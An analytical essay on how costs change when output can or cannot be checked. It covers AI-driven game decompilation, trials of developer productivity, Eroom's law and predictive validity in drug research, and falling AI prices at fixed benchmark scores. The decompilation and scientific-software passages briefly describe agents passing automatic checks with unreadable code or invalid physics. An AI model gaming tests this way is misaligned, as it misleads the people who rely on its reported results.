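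A finished program can also serve as an exact specification. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that customers receive. Hobbyists have long tried to recover the source code of old video games by writing new code and revising it until it compiles to a byte-for-byte copy of the published game. They call this matching decompilation.

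Decompiling a video game used to take teams of volunteers years. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a website where many of them tracked their progress, announced that it was closing. Its administrator said that AI had broken the community side of decompilation, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could speed up the process significantly with human guidance and review (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

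The byte-for-byte match lets an AI agent test its own work and keep trying for hours without a person to judge it, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains. The article also credits better tools and the five or six years that volunteers had already spent on many of the games. AI often finished the last part, where such projects used to stall, so the cost of the final months leaves out the cost of the earlier work.

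The cost of checkable work can fall suddenly, as progress on one game shows. In a chart that the programmer Simon Willison describes, the matched share of the code for Snowboard Kids 2 rose from 20% to 25% between early September and mid-November. It then reached 45% by December 2, after the game's developer had switched to a newer model and a more automated method. The later rate was about 20 times the earlier one. A forecast based on the first 11 weeks would have predicted that the project would take years to finish.

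The faster rate isn't a safe basis for a forecast either, because the new method started with the simplest functions. Functions, the separate routines that make up a program, differ greatly in difficulty, so the cost per matched function might rise within one game as the easy ones run out. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that this effort had matched 83% of the functions in a 2009 Call of Duty game. (A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.) The remaining 17% may cost far more per function.

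A byte-for-byte match also doesn't measure everything people want from decompiled code. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis says that a good match should look like something a programmer of that period would plausibly have written, with simple structures that later functions can share. An agent could pass the automatic test with code that nobody can read. The decomp.dev administrator complained that people were using AI just to push up the percentage of matched code.

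Checking gets harder when the result need not match the original exactly. Koebler also reports AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that mostly work. A developer can compare a clone's behaviour with the original's, but has to decide which of thousands of features to compare. A new program has no original to compare against, and its tests can be wrong. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised an AI agent as it wrote scientific software. The physicist found an invalid physical calculation that had passed every numerical test.

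### Code written and software delivered

Early trials found that AI tools helped most on an exactly specified exercise. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises an experiment in which all the developers wrote the same small web server, and those who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, were 56% more productive. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work, AI tools increased the number of completed tasks by 26%.

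Early-2025 AI tools slowed down experienced developers working on code they knew well. In a randomised trial by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developers listed tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many developers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without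 it.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. This supports METR's suspicion that the trial understated the speed-up, since the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. AI tools probably sped up these developers by late 2025, but the trial can't show by how much.

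Neither trial followed the code to its users. The best evidence on delivered software comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, who used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. This is an observational study, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who adopts such tools. Their estimates for agents that write code alongside the developer, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, depend enormously on the unit:

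| Unit of output | Increase after adopting a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 20% |

The 20% estimate for releases is uncertain. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's agents were about 1% and zero. The difference may be because Claude Code is the better tool or because its early adopters were more skilled.

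Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to publish. They fitted it to the effects of autocomplete tools, which help only with writing code. With their estimates, and with human effort held constant, a standard version of the formula is

g(next) = [0.75 · g^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

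where g is output at one stage as a multiple of what it was before the tool. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.3 times their old level. The formula turns this into 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and, three stages later, 1.09 times as many releases. The measured increase in releases was 10%. If the tool had produced an unlimited amount of code at no cost, the first term would vanish, the next stage would grow by at most 59%, and releases would still rise by only about 9%.

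Brooks's arithmetic gives a similar limit. But agents raised releases by about 20%, twice what the formula allows for a tool that only writes code, because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The limit rises as AI takes over more of the process, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what later agents can do.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them from mid-2025, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study doesn't cover the programs that companies write for themselves, which make up much of all custom software.

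The cost of delivered software also includes generating code that developers throw away and maintaining the code they keep. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into what users saved, so each surviving line cost 2.3 times as much as each generated line. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five agents and from human developers for 90 days after acceptance, and found that no agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. However, a team that keeps several times as many lines could still face several times the maintenance.

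None of these studies measured the full cost per release, but a rough calculation shows what it would depend on. Suppose a developer costs $200,000 a year and publishes ten releases, at $20,000 each. If an agent costing $40,000 a year raises the number of releases by 20%, to 12, each release still costs $20,000. Jellyfish, a company that sells software for managing engineering teams, says in *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026) that the heaviest users' spending on AI now rivals the cost of hiring someone. If the agent cost $200,000 a year, the 12 releases would cost about $33,000 each. To make up for the higher cost, the agent would have to produce better releases or many more of them.

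## Medicines: work that can be judged only at the end

A drug company may work on a molecule for ten years or more before it learns whether the drug helps patients, while a software company finds out within weeks whether users want a new release.

Medicine has two costs that change in very different ways. One is the cost of making a drug that already exists. Penicillin was extremely scarce in 1941, but American companies learned to grow the mould in large tanks, and within a few years it was cheap and common. A penicillin factory meets the conditions for an experience curve about as well as a steel-bolt factory does, because every batch is the same molecule and a laboratory can quickly check its purity.

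Drug prices, however, are a poor guide to this kind of learning. When a patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies, which often settle at around 10% of the original price, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Much of that drop comes from competition, since a patent owner can charge far more than the pills cost to make.

The other cost is finding a new drug and getting it approved. As with software, companies spend this money on products that don't yet exist.

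### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved by the industry's inflation-adjusted spending on research and development (R&D). This ratio halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. They called the trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

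The inverse of their measure is the cost of a new drug. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a blog post on the paper, puts that cost at $2.17 billion by 2010, including all the failures. A hundredfold rise implies that a new drug cost about $22 million in 1950, in constant dollars, and that the cost grew by about 8% a year.

Companies spend the money years before a drug is approved, but this delay hardly affects the trend. If spending grows at a steady rate, comparing each year's approvals with the spending of ten years earlier raises every point on the graph by the same factor and leaves the slope unchanged. Approvals held steady at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while spending per drug grew.

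Over the same decades, many of the tasks within drug research became much cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure came to take less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken 50 years before, and the cost of screening a molecule against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. A forecaster could have plotted a respectable curve for each task, but could not have predicted from those curves that the cost of a new drug would rise a hundredfold.

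The 2012 paper by Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes, which Lubroth summarises in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview published online. One was the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to beat a growing catalogue of good, cheap old ones. Another was the "cautious regulator", who asks for more evidence after each drug scandal and rarely relaxes the rules later. Companies also tended to "throw money at it" because profits had been high and big budgets brought status. Finally, the industry had a "basic research–brute force" bias, overestimating how much molecular biology and mass screening improve the chance that a molecule will work in people.

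### How a slightly better test beats many more tests

Mass screening gives fast, cheap answers to narrow questions, such as whether a molecule sticks to a certain protein, but it doesn't show whether a drug is safe and works in patients. Models of how engineers search for cheaper designs assume that they know at once whether a change has helped, but a drug company finds out only after a long series of trials in people. According to the FDA's description in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, Phase I trials test safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III trials test it in 300 to 3,000.

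The industry therefore depends on early tests to choose which molecules to try in people. Predictive validity is how well an early test's ranking of candidates matches their ranking on the result that finally matters. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Their model has three parts:

1. Every candidate has a true quality and a score on the early test. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is ρ.
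2. The company takes forward only candidates that score above a cutoff. A stricter cutoff requires more testing. If one candidate in 1,000 can pass, the company must test about 1,000 to find one.
3. A chosen candidate becomes a drug only if its true quality is above a second threshold, r.

Scores and quality are both measured in standard deviations from the average. A candidate that scores y has an average true quality of only ρ · y, because part of its high score is luck. Its chance of success is

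Φ( (ρ · y − r) / √(1 − ρ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose that one candidate in 100 would make a good drug, so r is 2.33. Two companies each choose one molecule to take into trials. A company that tests N candidates picks one whose score only one in N would reach. One company's early tests have a correlation of 0.4, and the other's have a correlation of 0.5.

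| Candidates tested | Score of the chosen one | Chance of success, ρ = 0.4 | Chance of success, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 12% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 25% | 41% |
| 10,000,000 | 5.20 | 39% | 62% |

The company with the better test has a 41% chance of success after testing 100,000 candidates, while its rival has a 39% chance after testing 10 million. At $1 a test, the first company spends $100,000 and the rival spends $10 million.

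This happens because very high scores are rare. Testing 100 times as many candidates raises the best score only from 4.26 to 5.20, or 22%, while raising the test's correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the expected quality of a candidate with any given score by 25%. With a very poor test, one with a correlation of 0.1, testing 10 million candidates instead of 1,000 raises the chance of success only from 2% to 3.5%.

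Improving the quality of tests does not always help more than running more of them. A company that tests only 100 candidates with a correlation of 0.4 has a 6% chance of success. Improving the correlation to 0.5 would raise that to 9%, but testing 1,000 candidates would raise it to 12%. Scannell and Bosley therefore claim only that, over much of the range they examined, a gain of 0.1 in the correlation raises the chance of success more than a tenfold increase in the number of tests. They think most people in drug research would regard a difference of 0.1 as too small to notice and a tenfold increase in testing as large.

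Several mediocre tests are also a poor substitute for one good test. In another of their examples, one candidate in ten is good. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds a good one for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70.

Scannell gave Lubroth an example of a slow test that was also a good one. In the early 1970s, the chemist Brian Warrington worked with James Black on drugs to reduce stomach acid. They tried some compounds on live animals, which let them measure acid production, side effects and how the body processed the drug all at once. Each round was expensive and covered very few compounds, but it provided a lot of information.

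Poor early tests raise the cost of each approved drug, which includes the cost of the failures. Suppose it costs $200 million on average to take a drug through trials, and one in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs $2 billion. If a better early test raises the success rate to one in five, the cost falls to $1 billion, even though the trials are no cheaper. A falling success rate can make the total cost rise while every individual task gets cheaper, whereas a fixed cost, such as a solar permit, can only stop the total from falling.

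Scannell and Bosley suggest that researchers found effective antibiotics because an animal with a bacterial infection is a good model of an infected person. In their account, the patents then expired, the generics became cheap, and there was little money left in finding more. Companies moved on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the animal and cell models are bad, and they still use those models because they have nothing better.

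The hypothesis is plausible, but the simulation shows only that small falls in predictive validity could have offset the gains in testing. Nobody has measured how far validity fell. To measure that, researchers would have to give patients many drug candidates, including ones that had failed the early tests. Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates will be educated guesses at best. The best support for the hypothesis is that clinical success rates are no higher than they were in the 1970s, despite the new tools.

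### Rival explanations

Stricter regulation raised costs. A 2024 report for the US health department attributes about 68% of a drug's out-of-pocket development cost to the three clinical phases and only 7% to the work before them, according to *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an article in the investor's newsletter The Century of Biology. The article also quotes George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the American company Regeneron, as saying that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000, though general inflation explains only about a threefold rise.

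Bad early tests fill the trials with drugs that fail, so it is a mistake to conclude from such figures, as some people do, that only the trials are the problem. Around 90% of the projects that reach human trials fail, Scannell told Lubroth, even though nearly all of them presumably did well in mice and cells. Cheaper trials and better early tests would each lower the cost of a drug.

Competition from good existing drugs explains why costs rose so persistently. A new law can raise costs once, but the stock of generics grows every year. Generics accounted for about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and account for more than 90% today. Each one makes it harder to sell a new drug for the same disease, so companies move to diseases that are harder to treat.

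Many people instead say that researchers have used up the easy targets. Scannell and Bosley object that this can be circular, because the only evidence that the remaining targets are harder is that finding drugs now costs more. Scannell also notes that the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and that many biological targets remain unused. The argument is stronger if "easy targets" means diseases with good early tests, because researchers can check whether a disease has such a test without looking at R&D costs.

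Part of the increase may have nothing to do with difficulty, because the cost of a drug is total spending divided by approvals, and companies spend more when they expect larger profits. The industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending in the early 1960s, but today it is less than its R&D spending. Scannell compares American cancer research to a gold rush, in which high prices have attracted so many companies to the same few targets that the average one probably earns little. Such crowding raises spending per approval even if new drugs are no harder to find.

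The unit of output, an approved drug, has also changed. Until 1962, American law did not require companies to prove that a drug worked. Some drugs approved in the 1950s would fail today, so part of the hundredfold rise in cost reflects better evidence. Scannell points out that most measures of productivity count an approval today the same as one in the 1960s. Spending per year of healthy life gained would be a fairer measure, but nobody can estimate those years very precisely, because doctors take decades to learn how best to use a drug.

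These explanations overlap too much for anyone to work out how much each contributed to the hundredfold rise. Effective older drugs push companies towards diseases with poor early tests, and stricter rules make each resulting failure more expensive.

### The end of the decline

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. According to Scannell's essay, Ringel and colleagues (2020) found that the number of drugs per billion dollars stopped falling and rose modestly. Approvals have since roughly doubled, to about 50 a year. The Century of Biology cites Scannell and says that the cost of a new drug is still rising exponentially, but Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars had been roughly flat since 2010. If productivity stayed flat while approvals doubled, spending has also about doubled.

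*The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) reports an improvement without using spending data. It follows more than 50,000 projects begun since 1990, counting a project as a success at each stage if it reached the next one within four years. At every stage, projects that entered between 2010 and 2013 failed less often than those that entered in the decade before, although the difference in Phase III was not statistically significant. They still failed more often in the clinical phases than projects did in the 1990s.

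Advances in genetics probably explain part of the improvement. If a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can build an early test around that gene and select patients who carry it. The Century of Biology reports that drugs whose mechanism has genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed. Scannell and Bosley's model would lead us to expect this, although they already knew about the rise in approvals when they wrote their paper.

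The newer drugs also treat fewer people. Ringel and colleagues found that the number of eligible patients per new drug had fallen, partly because companies now work more on rare diseases, and Pammolli and colleagues found that recent successes served relatively small groups. If the cost per approval stays at $2 billion while the number of eligible patients halves, the cost per eligible patient doubles. By that measure, the decline may not have ended.

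### Drugs found with AI

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, far more than the historical average. In Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, about 40% passed, in line with the average. ProMarket, an online magazine, describes the study as a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules. The Phase II comparison depends on the average used, since BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* puts the industry's current Phase II rate at 29%. BioSpace also reports that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. Four successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

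Newer data show a similar pattern. The health data company IQVIA (2026) found that 75% of small companies' AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable programmes. Phase II success rates were about the same for both groups. Too few AI-enabled programmes had completed Phase III to analyse.

Success in Phase I mostly means that a molecule is safe enough to continue, and a higher success rate there saves little money unless success rates in the later phases also rise. Suppose a trial costs $10 million in Phase I, $30 million in Phase II and $100 million in Phase III, and the success rates are 50%, 40% and 60%. Finding one successful drug then takes an average of 8.3 Phase I trials, 4.2 Phase II trials and 1.7 Phase III trials, at a total cost of about $375 million. Raising the Phase I rate to 85% lowers the total by only 9%, because the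 company still needs the same number of Phase II and Phase III trials. Raising the Phase II rate from 40% to 60% instead lowers it by 19%.

AI could also reduce the cost of the work before the trials, but even making that work free would save only about 7% of the out-of-pocket cost. To make a large difference, AI will therefore have to improve the choice of drugs. Scannell thinks that it can do this where companies start with realistic biological data, but that an AI trained on poor disease models will only produce wrong answers faster.

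The FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. In its Phase III trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but its head of R&D rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The target was also already known, as the FDA approved a drug that blocks the same protein in 2022, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. Zasocitinib is therefore evidence that computers can help design a good molecule, but it doesn't show that they can find out what causes a disease.

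Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test of that ability, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the molecule and the target. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. A Phase III trial began in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029. Other candidates have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that a drug that Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

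### What a forecaster could have known

A forecaster who assumed that experience lowers the cost of new drugs would have been badly wrong. Wright's law would have failed even with a negative learning rate, because a power law requires cost to change by the same factor each time cumulative output doubles. If the FDA had approved 25 drugs a year from 1950, the cumulative total would have doubled from 250 to 500 during the 1960s and doubled again by 1990. With cost growing 8% a year, the cost of a new drug would have risen 2.2-fold over the first doubling and 4.7-fold over the second.

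A Moore's-law forecast would have done much better, because it can extend a rising cost as easily as a falling one. In 1980, a forecaster with 30 years of data could have predicted that the cost of a new drug would rise about tenfold by 2010, which is roughly what happened. This trend, known as Eroom's law, was steady over those decades, and the forecaster would not have needed to know its cause.

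After 2010, the same method would have forecast that the cost would keep rising at the old rate, from $2.17 billion to about $7.4 billion over 16 years. That is 3.4 times too high if the cost has really been flat. Whether this counts as a forecast break depends on how variable the series was. With 60 years of data and a 16-year horizon, the typical forecast error is 4.5 times the typical yearly shock. Farmer and Lafond's relation between trends and shocks suggests a shock of about 8%, which would put the miss far outside the expected range. But they estimated that relation from products that were getting cheaper. If the typical shock was 14% or more, the miss falls within a 95% range. The number of approvals alone varied between 20 and 30 a year, so shocks that large are quite possible.

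The other way forecasts can break, when the product does not stay constant, is harder to dismiss. A 1955 approval required no proof that the drug worked, and many recent approvals are for rare diseases. An investor could have used the trend to estimate how much the industry would spend per approval, but it would not have helped a health service hoping for a drug for advanced Alzheimer's, because the figure is an average over whichever diseases companies managed to treat.

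## The price of AI at a fixed benchmark score

The cost of an approved drug is hard to interpret because each year's drugs differ from the last. AI models also change every year, but researchers can test them all on the same benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed method of scoring. One benchmark, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice test of physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Its questions don't change, so a score of 75% means the same thing for every model. The price at fixed performance is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score. It is the closest AI equivalent to the price of a steel bolt of a given size.

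Benchmarks also give reliable feedback, because each attempt can be checked immediately against an answer key. But they leave out most of the work around a real task. Someone has already decided what to ask, and the price covers only the computing that produces the answers. If a model scores 75%, a customer without an answer key can't tell which quarter of its answers are wrong.

### A thirteenfold fall each year

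*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, tracks five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, it finds the cheapest way to reach that score with any model and any amount of reasoning. The cost of a question is the number of tokens the model uses times the price per token.

Since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴, or 8%, of the original, a thirteenfold fall. Costs fell by 39–43% a quarter on the games and by 50–52% on mathematics, so work that cost $100 would cost $10 to $14 a year later in the games and $5 or $6 in mathematics. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the overall decline is four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing,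 the fastest improver in Farmer and Lafond's database.

In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a price about 725 times lower. This is one of the faster declines, equivalent to about 67% per quarter.

The price of AI at a fixed benchmark score leaves out other costs of using it, such as checking its output. Suppose an importer pays 30 cents per parcel for a model to work out the customs codes of 1,000 parcels, and $2,000 for a clerk to check them. If the model's price drops to $0.0004 per parcel, the AI bill falls from $300 to 40 cents, but the importer's total cost falls only from $2,300 to about $2,000.

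The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls more slowly over time. It falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches the score, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra while it is the only one selling that level of performance, and that competitors then quickly push the price down.

Because of this slowing, extending the early trend underestimates later prices. If the rate slows evenly over the two years, work that cost $100 at the start will cost about 29 cents at the end. A forecast that assumed the opening rate would last would be less than 2 cents, which is 16 times too low. The thirteenfold average mixes new and old performance levels, so it probably understates the next year's price fall for a score that a model has just reached and overstates it for one reached three years ago.

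### Why other estimates run from fivefold to 900-fold

In 2025, Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token fell for a fixed score on six benchmarks. Their estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For example, matching GPT-4's score on the PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024.

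The highest rates of price decline come from short records. Four models set successively lower prices for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, from $6.00 per million tokens in June 2024 to $0.18 in February 2025. The regression extrapolated this 33-fold fall in under eight months to a 400-fold fall per year. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, so rates estimated from those early months are a poor guide to a whole year.

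Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured the cost of running the whole benchmark instead of the price per token, because newer models often write many more tokens while reasoning. They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Cottier's team, but only 19 models for software engineering.

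How fast the price of AI falls depends heavily on which benchmark score is held fixed. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Forecasters therefore have to choose a score, just as they have to choose a list length for sorting algorithms, and their choice can change the estimated rate more than tenfold.

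Gundlach and colleagues also separated the causes of the fall in price by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so many companies compete to sell access to the same one, and none can charge much more than the computing costs. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attribute the remaining fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and model design.

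Hardware contributed less. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. With the threefold gain from algorithms, this gives a price fall of 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5-fold a year. A total fall of 5- to 10-fold a year leaves a factor of 1.1 to 2.2 for everything else, including thinner profit margins. This split is rough, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten between sources. The split matters for forecasting because better algorithms and chips can keep lowering the price, whereas profit margins can shrink only to zero.

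Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. At constant cost, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast. Customers who always want the best available answers have therefore faced rising costs, even though the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen at one of the fastest rates on record.

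### Following a model or following its ability

Price indices cover the whole market instead of one benchmark score, and their estimates vary even more. As with software, the main choice is between matched-model and hedonic indices.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark and costs $2 per million tokens all year. In June a rival launches a model that also scores 60% and costs 20 cents. The lowest price for a model that scores 60% has fallen by 90%, but a matched-model index records no change because neither company changes its price afterwards. A hedonic index captures the drop because it compares the new model's price with the usual price of that level of ability.

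Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculated both kinds of index for text and code models from 21,024 posted prices. To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). The hedonic index fell by 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

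The prices of existing models hardly moved, and the hedonic index fell in steps when new models came on sale. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu therefore warns that the estimated rate describes the 18 months studied and can't support a forecast.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to almost any company's models. Their hedonic price index, which holds constant a model's capability, speed and several other features, fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. The average price that buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because they took most of the gain as better models.

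| Measure | Source | Cost of $100 of work after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of a fixed score | Roodman | $8 |
| Lowest cost of a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | $10–20 |
| Hedonic index, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | $29 |
| Hedonic index, unweighted | Zhu | $60 |
| Average price paid per token | Zhang and colleagues | $83 |
| Matched-model index | Zhu | $93 |

The two hedonic indices cover different periods and weight models differently. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to models that people use more. When Zhu did the same on 56 models in 2025, the price decline was much steeper, so weighting probably explains part of the gap between the indices.

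It is harder to explain why the price of a fixed score falls so much faster than either hedonic index. One reason is that a hedonic index averages over all the models on sale, including expensive ones, while the price of a fixed score follows the cheapest model that reaches it. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest sufficiently capable model, and its price per token fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level of capability.

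Another likely reason is that newer models use fewer tokens per question. Suppose an old model costs $4 per million tokens and uses 75,000 tokens to reason through a question, while a new one costs $1 per million and needs only 400. The price per token has fallen fourfold, but the cost of the question has fallen 750-fold, from $0.30 to $0.0004. These made-up figures reproduce the GPQA Diamond example almost exactly, and an index of token prices would miss most of the fall. Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task but couldn't establish whether that price had fallen, because the only token counts available came from the summer of 2026.

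The right measure for a forecast depends on the buyer. The price at fixed performance is more useful for a library that wants to label a million old photographs and is satisfied with today's models. The average price paid is more useful for a company that moves its staff to the newest model every few months. The second kind of buyer seems to be more common on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, so buyers were leaving each fixed level of performance while its price was falling.

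### Scores that overstate ability

A benchmark score is a constant unit only if it always reflects the same ability. If a model's training data included the benchmark questions, a problem called contamination, the model may get them right without being able to answer similar ones. Suppose a small, cheap model can answer 55% of the questions without having memorised them, and has memorised the answers to half of the rest. It will score about 78%. If the target is 75%, the recorded price drops to whatever the small model costs, although nobody can buy 75% ability at that price.

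Zhu tested for contamination by checking whether a benchmark was unusually easy for models released in particular years, compared with their results on other benchmarks. Ten benchmarks link the older and newer parts of Zhu's capability scale. Zhu could test nine of them, and six showed signs consistent with contamination. These signs don't prove contamination, because models released in different years also differ in other ways.

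When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998), but the price index fell more slowly. Under one common correction for measurement error, the annual fall shrank from 53% to 30% (from 0.75 to 0.35 in logarithms). Under the main method, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

A price index can change this much because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. If a new model's lead over the old ones is only half as large as its scores suggest, the ranking stays the same, but the price of ability has fallen much less than those scores imply.

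The price at fixed performance doesn't use these distances, but it depends directly on a single benchmark, so it may be even more vulnerable to contamination. It is also vulnerable to luck. Scores on GPQA Diamond have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, according to Cottier's team, so a cheap model whose true score is 72% has a 16% chance of reaching 75%. If ten such models are tested, there is an 82% chance that at least one will reach 75%, and the method always selects the cheapest that does. As companies release more cheap models, such luck will make the price seem to fall slightly too fast.

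These biases probably can't account for a thirteenfold fall in price in each of three years, about 2,200-fold in total, because contamination and luck would have to make much weaker models look equal to stronger ones repeatedly. But they could easily account for a large part of one sudden drop on one benchmark.

### Prices below cost

An experience curve should describe what a product costs to make, but these studies use the prices that companies charge. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that investors have paid for AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen partly because companies subsidise their users.

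A constant subsidy makes AI look cheaper than it is, but only a growing subsidy makes its price fall faster than its cost. Suppose a company charged twice its costs at the start of a three-year period and half its costs at the end. If its price fell 2,200-fold, or about thirteenfold a year, its cost fell 550-fold, or a little over eightfold a year. Even this extreme change in pricing explains less than a fifth of the fall in price on a logarithmic scale.

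Over a few months, pricing decisions can matter far more than costs. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the three largest AI companies all reduced prices within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. At the average rate, an 80% fall would have taken more than seven months. Outsiders can't tell from the price whether the cut reflected cheaper computing, a thinner profit margin or a decision to lose money to gain customers.

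Open-weight models provide a partial check on whether prices fell because costs did, since a small company that hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that the prices of open-weight models also fell quickly, though slightly more slowly than those of closed ones, so most of the decline seems to reflect lower costs. Cottier's team investigated whether falling margins explained the price drops and found no clear evidence that they did.

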